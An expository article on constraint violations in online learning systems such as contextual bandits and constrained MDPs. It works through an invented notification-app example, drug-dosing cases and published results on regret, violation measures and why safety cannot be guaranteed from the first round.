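# Constraint violations while an online decision system learns

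## Learning by acting when costs are unknown

An online decision system makes a long series of choices and learns from the result of each one. Recommender systems often work this way, as do some programs that send notifications or assign doses in a clinical trial. Their operators want a high total of one outcome, such as clicks or recoveries, while keeping another, such as complaints or side effects, within a limit. When nobody knows beforehand how an action will affect the limited outcome, the system can find out only by taking the action, which may break the limit. Researchers study how often these constraint violations have to happen, and what an operator must know or give up to make them rarer.

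A phone app that sends notifications is a convenient case. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, describe a company that wants its notifications to draw customers into the app, while the chance that they tire of the messages and opt out stays below a threshold. Suppose the app has three messages and sends one of them to each user. The figures are invented:

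| Message | Click rate | Opt-out rate | What the learner knows at the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | both rates, because the app uses A now |
| B | 0.50 | 0.08 | neither rate |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | neither rate |

The company accepts an opt-out rate of at most 0.10. The limit applies to each message separately, so the app may not send C to a few users and offset their opt-outs with A's low rate. B is the best message within the limit, and anyone who could read the whole table would send it to everybody. The learner starts with only the row for A. It can keep sending A, which is safe but gives up 0.20 clicks per user, or it can try B and C, which it has no data to tell apart. If it tries C on 100 users, about 25 will opt out, compared with about 5 if it had sent them A.

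### One round of a contextual bandit

The standard model of such a learner is the contextual bandit. The name comes from a gambler who faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", that look identical but pay differently. In each round, the learner first observes a context, which for the app would be whatever it has on record about the user, such as the time zone or how many recent notifications the user opened. The learner then picks one action and observes that action's reward, which is 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise, and its cost, which is 1 if the user opts out and 0 otherwise. It updates its estimates, and the next user arrives.

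Real feedback is often delayed. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) describes a router, a program that chooses which language model should answer each prompt. The router stores the context of every request so that a human rating that arrives hours later can still correct its estimates.

A single opt-out reveals little about a message, since even message A loses one user in twenty. The limit in the example applies to the mean cost, which is the probability of an opt-out. This mean must not exceed the threshold τ, which is 0.10 here.

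The learner observes nothing about the messages it did not send, so it never finds out whether a user who ignored A would have clicked on B or opted out on receiving C. In his textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), Slivkins compares three cases. An investor who buys one stock can still look up how all the others moved that day. A shop that sells a song at one price can infer that the same customer would have paid any lower price. A news site that shows one headline learns only about that headline. The app is like the news site, for costs as well as clicks. A learner can draw conclusions about actions it did not take only by assuming some relation between actions. Pacchiano and colleagues, for instance, mostly assume that reward and cost are linear functions of an action's known features, so that data on one action carry over to others with similar features. The three messages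 have no such structure, so the learner cannot use data on B to predict the results of C.

*Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (Jeunen and Wheeler, 2025) reports a trial among 6.4 million users of a tax-filing app, half of whom received messages from a system that learned timing, channel and wording as it went. Its messages produced 21% fewer unsubscribes than the hand-made rules the company had used before. Both authors work for Aampe, which builds the system, so there is reason for some caution about the size of the effect. They also call unsubscribes irreversible, which matters more here than the percentage because a user who unsubscribes after a badly chosen message does not come back when the system's estimates improve.

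The reward and the cost take different forms in other applications. An item that a recommender shows may attract clicks but make people less likely to return to the site. *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, 2025) gives the example of an adaptive dose trial, in which the patient's characteristics are the context, the dose is the action, the benefit is the reward and an adverse event is the cost. A router that chooses among language models gets feedback only on the model it picks, because trying every model on every prompt would multiply the bill by the number of models. In *Chance-Constrained Personalized LLM Routing with Online Preference Learning* (2026), the price of each model is known, and the constraint applies to user satisfaction, which is unknown.

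### Policies and regret

A policy is a rule that gives, for each context, an action or a probability for each action. For example, a policy could be to send B to users who opened the last notification and A to everyone else. In the three-message example, every user has the same rates to keep the arithmetic short, so a policy is just a choice of message or a set of probabilities over A, B and C.

Exploration means choosing an action partly for what its outcome will teach. It usually costs reward in the short run, and regret measures how much. In the constrained problem, regret is the reward lost, summed over T rounds, compared with always taking the best action that respects the limit:

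Regret(T) = Σ (μ* − μ(aₜ)), summed over rounds t = 1 to T,

where μ(aₜ) is the mean reward of the action taken in round t and μ* is the mean reward of the best permitted action. In the example μ* = 0.50, so each A adds 0.20 to the regret and a thousand of them add 200 lost clicks. Each C subtracts 0.10, because C earns more clicks than B. A learner that ignores the limit can therefore have negative regret. Low regret is good news only together with a separate account of the costs.

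A learner that always sends A has regret 0.20 × T, which grows linearly, so its average loss per round stays at 0.20. Regret is sublinear when it grows more slowly than T, so that the average loss per round goes to zero. If regret grows like √T, it is on the order of 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, and the average loss falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

How fast regret grows depends on how the learner explores. The simplest method tries every action a fixed number of times and then commits to the one with the best average. Slivkins shows that its regret over T rounds grows at most like T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of actions. Methods that adjust their exploration to earlier results have regret that grows like √T, and no method does better in the worst case. For a million rounds, T^(2/3) is 10,000 and √T is 1,000. These results apply to problems without a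 cost limit.

### Confidence bounds

To adjust its exploration, a learner needs to know how far to trust an average. A confidence bound is an upper or lower limit, computed from data, that contains the true mean with a stated probability. The usual tool is Hoeffding's inequality. Take n independent observations between 0 and 1. The probability that their average misses the true mean by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a failure probability δ and solving for ε gives the distance to allow on each side of the average:

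ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

Suppose the app has sent B to 100 users and 8 of them opted out. With δ = 0.05, ln(2/δ) is about 3.69 and ε is about 0.136. The average is 0.08, so the interval runs from 0 (a rate cannot be negative) to 0.216. B might be harmless, or it might have twice the permitted opt-out rate. With a hundred times the data, 800 opt-outs among 10,000 users, ε is ten times smaller, about 0.014, and the upper bound is 0.094, which is below the threshold.

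C is much easier to judge than B because its true rate is 0.15 away from the threshold, while B's is only 0.02 away, and the data needed grow with the inverse square of that distance. If 25 of 100 users opt out under C, the interval runs from 0.114 to 0.386, entirely above 0.10. Showing that B is below the threshold takes about 4,600 sends at an observed rate of 0.08. Hoeffding's inequality gives somewhat wider intervals than necessary here because it ignores the low variance of rare events, so sharper inequalities would need fewer sends for B.

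Such bounds are harder to use in a bandit because the learner chooses which data to collect based on the data it already has. Slivkins gives the example of an algorithm that tries an action twice, tries it a third time only if both rewards were zero, and then never tries it again. The number of observations here depends on the rewards observed, so the inequality does not directly apply. The solution is to use bounds that hold simultaneously for every action and every possible number of trials. Slivkins uses the wider distance √(2 ln T / n), which makes all the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − 2/T². For T = 10,000 and n = 100, this distance is 0.43, about three times the 0.136 above.

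### Optimism

Optimism means acting on the most favourable value that the confidence bounds allow. The best-known optimistic algorithm, UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), tries each action once and then always takes the one with the highest upper bound on its reward.

Suppose B has had 200 sends and 100 clicks, and C has had 20 sends and 10 clicks. Both averages are 0.50. With the simple 95% formula, B's upper bound is 0.60 and C's is 0.80 because C has had fewer sends, so the learner sends C. If C is better, the learner has found the better message. If not, further sends lower C's average and upper bound until the learner switches to B. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) presents a version in which the width of the bound is √(3 ln t / (2N)), where t is the current round and N is the number of times the learner has taken the action. While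 an action goes unused, N stays fixed and ln t grows slowly, so the action's upper bound eventually becomes the highest and the learner tries it again.

Suppose all the bounds hold, and let r be the distance from the chosen action's estimated mean to its upper bound. The chosen action's upper bound is at least as high as the best action's upper bound, which is at least the best action's true mean. The chosen action's true mean is at most 2r below its own upper bound, so the round loses at most 2r. Since r shrinks like one over the square root of the number of times the learner has taken that action, an optimistic learner can be badly wrong about an action only while it has little data on it. Adding up the losses over T rounds and K actions gives regret on the order of √(K T ln T).

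None of this protects the users of the app. UCB1 looks at clicks alone, and since C has the highest click rate it would settle on C and lose a quarter of the recipients. Adding the rule "drop a message once the lower bound on its opt-out rate exceeds 0.10" would remove C, but only after something like a hundred people had received it. Before the first send, the interval for the opt-out rate is 0 to 1 for both B and C. A learner that is optimistic about costs tries both. One that is pessimistic, and acts on the least favourable value the bounds allow, tries neither and stays with A forever. Hu and colleagues put the difficulty in general terms: a decision can be informative and still inadmissible, because its cost is uncertain. (This is also why no learner can promise to respect the limit from the first round without some prior knowledge.)

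### When actions change later states

A contextual bandit assumes that today's message has no effect on how the user responds tomorrow, which is often false for notifications. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Should I send this notification?*, point out that a system that counts only the immediate response will always send, because an unsent notification has no chance of a click and the annoyance comes later. They built a model for Twitter in which a user's chance of opening the next notification depends on how many in a row the user has just opened or ignored.

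A Markov decision process has states (here the user's current run of opened or ignored notifications), actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state after an action. A policy chooses an action in each state, and its value is the expected total reward over an episode, for instance a week of notifications to one user. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost for each action in each state and a threshold on the expected total cost. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies CMDPs whose episodes have a fixed number of steps. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost stays within the threshold. The learner does not know the transition probabilities and estimates them by running policies, some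 of which may exceed the threshold. Because the threshold applies to an expected total, a policy can satisfy it and still have single steps, or whole episodes, with a high cost.

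## What counts as a violation

The notification company wants an opt-out rate of at most 0.10, but this could mean the rate among all users over a year, the expected rate under today's policy, or the rate for a particular message that the app sends to a particular user. A learner can meet one of these limits and break another in the same round, and researchers call breaking any of them a "violation".

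Each action a has a mean cost c(a). In round t, the learner follows a policy πₜ, whose expected cost c(πₜ) is the average of c(a) weighted by the probability of each action. The learner then draws an action aₜ, with mean cost c(aₜ), and observes the actual cost yₜ.

| Limit | Formula |
| --- | --- |
| Cumulative | Σ c(πₜ) ≤ τT |
| Cumulative, counting only the excess | Σ max(0, c(πₜ) − τ) grows more slowly than T |
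| Stage-wise, on the policy | c(πₜ) ≤ τ in every round |
| Stage-wise, on the action taken | c(aₜ) ≤ τ in every round |
| Realised cost | P(yₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ in every round |

Because the learner works from estimates, the guarantees for the two stage-wise limits usually hold only with high probability. If the excess-only total is zero, every policy met the stage-wise limit on policies. If it is above zero, it measures the total amount by which policies exceeded that limit.

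### Whether cheap rounds can pay for costly ones

Suppose the app serves 1,000 users a day. It sends everyone message C on Monday and message A from Tuesday to Thursday. The expected opt-outs are 250 on Monday and 50 on each later day. The total is 400, which is the most a limit of 0.10 allows for 4,000 users, so the cumulative limit holds. If days under the limit don't offset days over it, the violation is 150 expected opt-outs, all from Monday.

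Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, called this effect "error cancellations". Later papers call the total that allows cancellation the "weak" violation, and the one that does not the "strong", "positive" or "hard" violation. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, point out that a learner can have zero weak violation and still often be unsafe. If it alternates between an unsafe policy with high reward and an overcautious one with low reward, its regret and weak violation can both be zero, although it is unsafe in every second episode.

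Some standard algorithms do behave like this. They penalize violations, raising the penalty when the policy breaks the limit and lowering it when the policy is safely within the limit, which can make the policy oscillate. Müller and colleagues ran such an algorithm on a small random CMDP with five states, five actions and five steps. Its average violation shrank, but individual episodes kept breaking the limit throughout the run. A modified version, with extra terms to damp the oscillation, settled on a safe policy. The researchers had designed the problem so that reward and safety conflicted, because otherwise the limit would have been easy to satisfy and the policy would not have oscillated.

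A bound on the strong total also limits the number of bad episodes. If the total excess over K episodes is at most K^0.5, then at most K^0.5/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. For 10,000 episodes and ε = 0.1, that is at most 1,000 episodes, ignoring constants. Müller and colleagues prove a much weaker bound, growing like K^0.93, for their own algorithm. By the same arithmetic, that bound allows every episode to exceed the limit by 0.1 until K reaches about 10¹⁴, though the algorithm did better in their simulations.

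The distinction still affects what researchers can prove. In *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025) bound the positive violation by about √T when costs come from a fixed distribution. When an adversary may change the costs between episodes, they bound only the total in which negative violations cancel positive ones. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) first presents an algorithm for the version with cancellation, then has to alter it for the hard version so that only positive estimated violations add to the penalty on cost.

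### Safe policies that keep taking an unsafe action

Counting only the excess does not remove every kind of averaging, because a policy's expected cost is itself an average over actions.

*Strategies for Safe Multi-Armed Bandits with Logarithmic Regret and Risk* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) shows this with two actions ("arms"). Arm 1 has mean reward 1/2 and risk 0, and arm 2 has mean reward 1 and risk 1. The limit on risk is α. If α = 0.1 and there are 1,000 rounds, a learner who knew all the means would take arm 2 for 100 rounds and arm 1 for the other 900 under the cumulative limit. Under the stage-wise limit on the policy, it would take arm 2 with probability 0.1 in every round. Either way, the average reward is 0.55 and the learner takes arm 2, which always does harm, about 100 times.

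The excess-only total distinguishes these two schedules. The first exceeds the limit by 0.9 in each of its 100 rounds with arm 2, for a total of 90. The second has a total of zero because its policy never goes above 0.1, so it satisfies its constraint in every round. It will still take arm 2 in a tenth of all rounds indefinitely, even with nothing left to learn. Limiting each action taken, instead of the policy, would rule out arm 2 altogether and reduce the best permitted reward to 0.5.

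The same happens with the three messages. Under a stage-wise limit on the policy, the best choice is to send C to as many users as the limit allows and B to the rest. If a share p of users receives C, the expected opt-out rate is 0.08 + 0.17p, which reaches 0.10 at p = 0.02/0.17, or about 11.8%. Among 100,000 users, about 11,800 receive C. Compared with sending B to everyone, the company gains about 1,180 clicks and loses 2,000 more users. Under a limit on each action, the company never sends C once it knows the rates.

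Pacchiano and colleagues study both stage-wise limits. They argue that a limit on each action often makes a learner too cautious, and that the learner earns more reward under a limit on the policy's expected cost. The expected-cost limit is also partly defensible from the user's side. If the app draws the message at random, every user has an opt-out chance of 0.10 before the draw. After the draw, though, the app sends some users a message that it knows has an opt-out rate of 0.25.

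Chen and colleagues want to count that second fact. They replace ordinary regret with a sum in which each round adds the larger of two numbers, the reward lost and the amount by which the action's mean risk exceeds the limit:

Σ max( μ* − μ(aₜ), c(aₜ) − τ ).

Each C now adds 0.15 to the app's total instead of subtracting 0.10. Each A still adds 0.20, so a dull but harmless message counts as worse than one that drives away a quarter of its recipients. This happens because the measure puts clicks and opt-outs on one scale, and an operator who cares more about opt-outs would have to give them more weight. The measure is still useful over many rounds, since it can grow slowly only if both A and C become rare.

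An algorithm designed for the limit on policies can violate the stricter limit many times, even when the best policy is the same under both. Chen and colleagues simulated four arms with a risk limit of 0.5. The arm with the highest reward for its risk had a mean risk of exactly 0.5, so the best policy under either limit was to take it every time. Over 50,000 rounds, two earlier algorithms that search over policies took the one unsafe arm at least 8,000 times, while the algorithm that chooses among single arms took it about 550 times.

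### Limits on the cost that occurs

All the limits so far apply to average outcomes. In *Safety by Design*, Dragazis and Pacchiano (2026) argue that limiting the average is not enough when an action also affects the spread of outcomes. Their main example is a drug whose toxicity becomes higher and less predictable as the dose increases.

Suppose that toxicity at the full dose is normally distributed across patients, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the limit is 0.5. The full dose satisfies a limit on the mean, but about 31% of the patients who take it will have a toxicity above 0.5. If lowering the dose reduces the mean and standard deviation by the same proportion, the doctor must lower it until both are about 69% of their full-dose values to keep at most 5% of patients above the limit.

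For a yes-or-no outcome such as opting out, the difference disappears. An opt-out counts as 1, so for any threshold τ below 1, P(yₜ ≤ τ) ≥ 1 − δ means that the chance of an opt-out is at most δ. With δ = 0.10, this is the same as the company's limit on each message.

The symbol δ is often confusing because it has two meanings. In a guarantee about mean costs, δ is the chance that the learner's confidence bounds are wrong and it therefore takes an action it should have ruled out. In a limit on realised cost, δ is the rate of bad outcomes that the operator accepts even when everything is known. Dragazis and Pacchiano use separate symbols for the two. A δ of 0.05 per patient permits about 50 bad outcomes among 1,000 patients. The simplest way to be 95% sure of having none is to divide 0.05 by 1,000, which limits each patient's risk to 0.00005.

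Realised costs can also add up. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, require the running total to stay within a budget B at every step, with certainty:

P( y₁ + … + yₖ ≤ B for every step k ) = 1.

A car's fuel is an example of a limit on actual cost, since a car cannot run on the fuel it expects to have. The best policy under a limit on expected cost can provably exceed a limit on actual cost by an arbitrary amount. A good policy also has to keep track of how much of the budget it has used; otherwise it must either be too careful throughout or risk running out. Even unlimited data would not close the gap between the two kinds of limit. *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026) makes this point about strategies whose expected cost is within budget but whose actual cost has a heavy tail above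 it.

### Five rounds of the app

Here is a short log of the app, again with invented choices. The threshold is 0.10, so the allowance for five rounds is 0.50.

| Round | Policy | Message sent | Policy's expected cost | Message's mean cost | Opt-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | always A | A | 0.050 | 0.05 | no |
| 2 | 90% B, 10% C | C | 0.097 | 0.25 | no |
| 3 | 50% A, 50% C | A | 0.150 | 0.05 | no |
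| 4 | always B | B | 0.080 | 0.08 | yes |
| 5 | always A | A | 0.050 | 0.05 | no |
| Total | | | 0.427 | 0.48 | 1 |

The cumulative limit holds because 0.427 is less than 0.50. The excess-only total is 0.05, all from round 3. Round 3 also breaks the stage-wise limit on the policy, even though the user happened to receive the harmless message A. Round 2 breaks the limit on the action taken, although its policy is within bounds.

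Round 4 is the only round in which a user opted out. Whether this counts as a violation depends on how the rule is worded. It does if no user may ever opt out, but not if each user is allowed a 10% chance of opting out, since B's chance is 8%. Counting opt-outs instead gives one in five, twice the permitted rate.

The operator of a real app would see only the policies, the messages and the opt-outs, because the learner is still trying to find out the mean costs in the two columns. An operator who judged by opt-outs alone would blame round 4, even though the app sent its best message in that round, and would overlook round 2.

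### A safe result from unsafe training

Some guarantees apply only to the policy that the learner outputs at the end, so constraint violations during learning do not count.

The result of Liu and colleagues on CMDPs is an example. They consider two goals. Under "relaxed feasibility", the returned policy must have an expected reward within ε of the best and an expected cost of at most τ + ε. Under "strict feasibility", the cost must be at most τ, with no allowance. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, their algorithm needs about

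SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility, and SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility,

leaving out constants and logarithms. Here ζ is the Slater margin, the largest distance below the threshold that any policy can achieve. With ten states, two actions, seven steps, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.5, the first formula gives 686,000 episodes and the second about 134 million. Both counts match known lower bounds, so no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

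Strict feasibility is described in the abstract as the setting in which no violation is allowed, but the proof allows violations during training if later caution offsets them. During training the algorithm uses optimistic estimates of cost, so its policies can exceed the limit. The bound on the total overshoot grows like √(SAH³K) over K episodes. To compensate, the algorithm aims for a threshold lower than the limit by Δ = ζε/(2H), which reduces the total cost by KΔ over the same episodes. This reduction matches the overshoot bound when K reaches SAH³/Δ², or 4SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), which is why strict feasibility needs more episodes.

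The returned policy is a mixture of all the policies used in training. For each episode, it picks one at random and follows it throughout. Its expected cost is the average of theirs, so it can be within the limit even when many of theirs are not. In that case, anyone who uses the mixture after training will still sometimes run a policy whose expected cost is over the limit.

None of this is a problem if training takes place in a sufficiently accurate simulator, where a violation harms nobody and only the returned policy matters. For a learner that trains on real users or patients, the strong total is more informative. Müller and colleagues give the example of a car that hits a wall in one episode, and note that driving very carefully in the next episode does not undo the crash.

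### Budgets, complaint rates and patients

A cumulative limit on realised cost suits a monthly budget, because a dollar saved on Monday can pay for a click on Friday. Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget* describes a system in which, for most campaigns, an advertiser who sets an average of $10 a day may pay up to $20 on a busy day but no more than $304 (30.4 times the average) in a month. The system can still overshoot, but Google can correct this because money can be refunded. In an example from Google's *About spending limits*, a day's clicks cost $23 and Google covers the $3 above the daily limit.

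Limits on complaint rates usually fall between cumulative and stage-wise limits. Gmail calculates a bulk email sender's spam rate once a day, and Google asks senders to keep it below 0.1% and never reach 0.3%. Within a day, recipients who do not complain offset those who do, so a sender can try a doubtful subject line on a small share of its list. But a low rate on one day does not offset a high rate on another. The limit also applies to observed complaints, not the true rate, so small senders can reach it by chance. Someone who sends 1,000 emails a day with a true complaint rate of 0.05% will still reach 0.3% on about 1.4% of days, or five days a year.

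When the cost is a risk to patients, the limit should apply at least to the treatment each patient receives. Chen and colleagues use data from a trial of a rheumatoid arthritis drug, in which 75 mg helped 46.9% of patients and 18.4% had infections, while 300 mg helped 53.7% and 29.3% had infections. Suppose these are the true rates and the limit on infections is 21%. Under a limit on the policy's expected cost, the best policy would give 300 mg to about 24% of patients and 75 mg to the rest, which raises the share helped from 46.9% to 48.5%. Nearly a quarter of patients would then receive a dose known to exceed the limit, and the lower risk to the others does not protect them. Under a limit on each action, everyone would receive 75 mg. *Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (Ben Yahmed, El Ferchichi and colleagues, 2026) also names medical trials as a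 case where a learner must not alternate between caution and violation, and for that reason its measure counts only the shortfall. If side effects range from mild to dangerous, a mean can hide the dangerous ones, and a limit on realised cost is the better choice.

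## Why no learner can guarantee safety from the first round

Suppose the notification company wants every message the app sends to respect the opt-out limit, from the first user onwards. The company also wants the app to end up sending the best message within the limit. If the app starts with nothing but the rates for A, no learner can promise both. The argument has five premises:

1. Nobody knows the cost of an action before trying it.
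2. The only way to observe the cost is to take the action for real.
3. Trying one action reveals nothing about the cost of another.
4. The limit applies to every action the learner takes, from the first round.
5. In the long run the learner must do nearly as well as the best safe action, which means that its regret must be sublinear.

Each premise is plausible for the app, but the five contradict one another.

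Message A is an exception to premise 1. Without any exception, whatever a learner did in the first round might exceed the limit. Pacchiano and colleagues call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" for this reason. The app can safely send A in every round, but it has no safe way to learn about B.

### Two worlds that look the same

The proof compares two possible worlds. World 1 is the example as described so far. World 2 differs only in B's opt-out rate.

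| Message | Click rate in both worlds | Opt-out rate in world 1 | Opt-out rate in world 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The best safe message is B in world 1 and A in world 2. As long as the app sends only A, users respond the same way in both worlds. Whatever rule the learner follows, when it first sends B or C can therefore depend only on the responses to A and its own random draws. The probability p that the app sends B or C at least once in T rounds is thus the same in both worlds.

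In world 2, every send of B or C breaks the limit, so if the company accepts a failure probability of δ, p can be at most δ. But p has the same value in world 1, so the app sends A to everybody there with probability at least 1 − δ, even though B would have been safe.

With δ = 0.05 and 100,000 users, the app therefore has at least a 95% chance of losing 20,000 clicks in world 1. In the remaining 5% of cases, it would get the most clicks by sending C to everyone, for a regret of −10,000. The expected regret is then at least 0.95 × 20,000 − 0.05 × 10,000 = 18,500 clicks. For a million users it is at least 185,000, so the regret grows linearly with the number of users.

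Randomizing doesn't help. If the app sent B to one user in a thousand, picked at random, it would be practically certain to break the limit in world 2 before it reached 100,000 users. To keep the probability of that at 5%, it would have to send B to about one user in two million, which is too few to learn anything from. Knowing all the click rates in advance wouldn't help either, because they are the same in both worlds.

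The proof treats one send of B in world 2 as a failure, and for that reason it does not imply that a learner must violate the limit many times. If 20% of recipients opt out, the simple 95% interval for B lies above 0.10 after about 185 sends. Some 37 of those users would opt out, compared with about 9 if they had received A, and the app could then go back to A for good. Chen and colleagues prove that with their algorithm the expected number of unsafe actions grows only like the logarithm of T. (Lower bounds on that number are a separate matter, which the next section takes up.)

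### The same result in the literature

In a remark in the 2025 version of their paper, Pacchiano and colleagues say that the problem with a limit on each action is unsolvable for a multi-armed bandit, meaning a bandit whose actions are unrelated. Their reasons amount to premises 2 and 3, and the remark is more an explanation than a formal proof.

In *Safe Learning in Tree-Form Sequential Decision Making*, Bernasconi, Cacciamani and colleagues (2022) study an agent that repeatedly goes through a tree of decisions and chance events, as a player does in a card game, and receives a random utility and a random cost at the end. They prove that any algorithm that keeps the cost below a threshold in every iteration with high probability has, in general, linear regret. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that the result doesn't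 depend on the tree structure, since it holds even for simple multi-armed bandits.

A more general version comes from Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*. Their learner starts with a class of possible cost functions, one of which is the true one, and a set of actions that are safe under all of them. After each round it learns enough to work out the loss that any action would have brought, but it gets only a noisy reading of the cost of the action it took. Now suppose that some set P of actions has these properties:

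- Every action in P is safe.
- Even a learner that knew the exact cost of everything in P could not rule out that any given action outside P is unsafe.
- The best action in P is worse than the best safe action by at least c* per round.

Sridharan and Yoo prove that, under these conditions, a learner that respects the limit in every round has regret of at least c*T. The second property means the learner cannot expand P, however much data it collects there. In the app, P contains only A, and c* is 0.20. (Their bound leaves out the small allowance for δ that reduced the figure above to 0.185 per user.) The learner in their model has full information about losses, so only the unknown costs can be the obstacle.

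They also describe less obvious cases in which a learner gets stuck. In each round, a cautious learner gives up some reward by taking an action that is certainly safe instead of a better one that only might be, and in return it may reduce its uncertainty about costs. In these cases, it keeps giving up reward even after its safe actions can teach it little more. No safe learner can have sublinear regret if, however it chooses among the certainly safe actions, the average reward given up stays above a fixed multiple of the remaining uncertainty about the costs of the actions taken.

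### Linear costs and a safe action that reveals nothing

A learner can get stuck even when its actions are closely related, as an example from Sridharan and Yoo shows. Premise 3 therefore isn't necessarily a weak point, even though many actions in practice resemble each other.

Each action a is a list of d numbers, and its cost is the inner product f·a, where f is an unknown list of the same length with norm at most 1. An action is safe if f·a ≤ 0. Because costs are linear, good estimates of the costs of d linearly independent actions would be enough to estimate the cost of any other action. But the only action guaranteed to be safe at the start is a = 0, because f·0 = 0 for every possible f. Even if the learner takes this action a million times, it observes only noise around zero and gains no information about f.

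Suppose a machine has a single control that an operator can turn up or down, and harm may not rise above its present level. Harm increases in one direction and decreases in the other, but nobody knows which. Leaving the control alone doesn't reveal the direction, and a small turn either way might break the rule.

In this example the known action lies exactly on the limit. Suppose instead that the limit is f·a ≤ b, for some b above zero. Because f has norm at most 1, every action of norm b or less is now safe. The operator can turn the machine slightly in both directions, see where harm rises, and work outwards from there. Sridharan and Yoo show that regret then grows like (d/b)√T, up to logarithmic factors. In the slides for their paper, Bernasconi and colleagues make the same distinction for their decision trees. Regret is proportional to T if the known strategy sits exactly on the limit,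 but sublinear regret is possible if it is strictly inside, and regret falls as its distance from the limit grows.

A relation between actions therefore helps only if the learner can take a safe action whose cost depends on what is still unknown. The five premises rule out such an action, but many real problems have one, so the impossibility result does not apply to them.

### Finding out the cost beforehand

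A company usually knows more about a new message than premise 1 assumes. Suppose it sent B to 10,000 users in another country last year and 800 opted out. These figures gave an upper bound of 0.094 earlier, so B counts as safe before the first round and the two-world proof no longer applies. World 2 is inconsistent with the data unless users here respond differently. If they are 0.7 percentage points more likely to opt out than users in the other country, the bound on their rate is already above the limit. Collecting the data also carried a risk, which fell on last year's users, because the company sent them B without knowing its opt-out rate.

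Experience with other messages is a weaker kind of prior knowledge. If only one new message in fifty has exceeded the limit, then sending B has a 2% chance of exceeding it, which is within a δ of 5%. But this guarantee holds only on average over the kinds of messages the company writes, whereas the one in the two-world proof has to hold in each world separately. The company therefore has no protection if B is the bad one. The risk also grows with each new message. The chance that at least one exceeds the limit is about 4% with two new messages and about 6% with three, which is more than δ allows.

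*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) asks how anyone can learn which actions are catastrophic without trying them. One answer it lists is full prior knowledge of the constraint, which it notes may not be available in practice. It is much easier to know one safe action in advance. Stradi and colleagues observe that many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's setting, the zero action is safe because its cost is zero and the threshold is positive. Knowing such an action lets the learner play the first round safely, but doesn't reveal the costs of the other actions.

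Premise 2 fails if the learner can observe costs somewhere the limit does not apply, such as in a simulator or a test with paid volunteers. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) gives a formal model that fits such tests. The learner takes measurements on one set of actions and must then identify the best safe action in another set. It can do so because the same unknown linear function determines the costs in both sets.

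In practice, that link between test and reality is hard to establish. If a simulator gives B an opt-out rate of 0.08, B is safe only if its real rate is at most 0.02 higher. The company can't check this against real responses to B without sending B. It could instead check the simulator on A and assume that the error for B is about the same, but that replaces premise 2 with an assumption about how similar the two messages are. Testing on volunteers raises a similar problem, because people who agree to receive test messages may be more patient than the average user. The volunteers may also opt out or suffer side effects, and the test avoids a violation only because the company's limit doesn't cover them.

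*Safe Quantum Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2026) describes an exception to premise 2. If the actions are inputs to a quantum circuit, the learner can query many of them at once in a superposition that gives little weight to unsafe ones. After each query, a measurement checks a safety flag. The more weight the unsafe actions have, the more likely the flag is to set off a "bomb" that ends the run. This lets the learner find the safe actions while keeping the total chance of an explosion below a chosen ε. But the bound on its regret includes a term proportional to 1/ε, so the chance cannot be made exactly zero here either. The method also doesn't help an app choose which messages to send its users, because the app can't send messages in superposition.

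### Inferring one cost from another

The simplest way to drop premise 3 is to find a safe action whose opt-out rate indicates the rates of the others. Suppose the company knows from experience that its users are either tolerant, with opt-out rates of 0.05 for A and 0.08 for B, or easily annoyed, with rates of 0.09 and 0.20. A is safe in both cases, so the app can send A until it knows which kind of users it has, and it learns whether B is safe without ever trying B. By Hoeffding's inequality, telling 0.05 from 0.09 at the 95% level takes about 4,600 sends. If the users are tolerant, the app loses about 920 clicks during those sends and can then switch to B, so the regret stops growing.

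Sridharan and Yoo make the general version of this assumption for finite sets of actions. Any two cost functions that are possible at the start must differ by at least Δ₀ on some action already known to be safe. Their regret bound contains a factor of 1/Δ₀, because smaller differences take longer to detect.

Where actions vary continuously, the learner can instead take small steps away from a safe one. This works for drug doses, since a doctor can give a tenth of one, but not for the app, which must send all of message B or none of it. For linear costs, Pacchiano and colleagues state this condition as star-convexity, which means that the available actions include every point on the straight line from the safe action to any other available action.

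All of this depends on an assumption that the learner cannot fully test without risk. In the example with two kinds of user, there might be a third kind, with a rate of 0.05 for A and 0.20 for B. The app would measure the usual rate for A, classify B as safe and send it to everyone. Similarly, if toxicity rises gently up to a dose of 0.3 and then jumps, data from doses below 0.3 will look linear, and a learner that extrapolates to 0.4 will harm the patient without warning.

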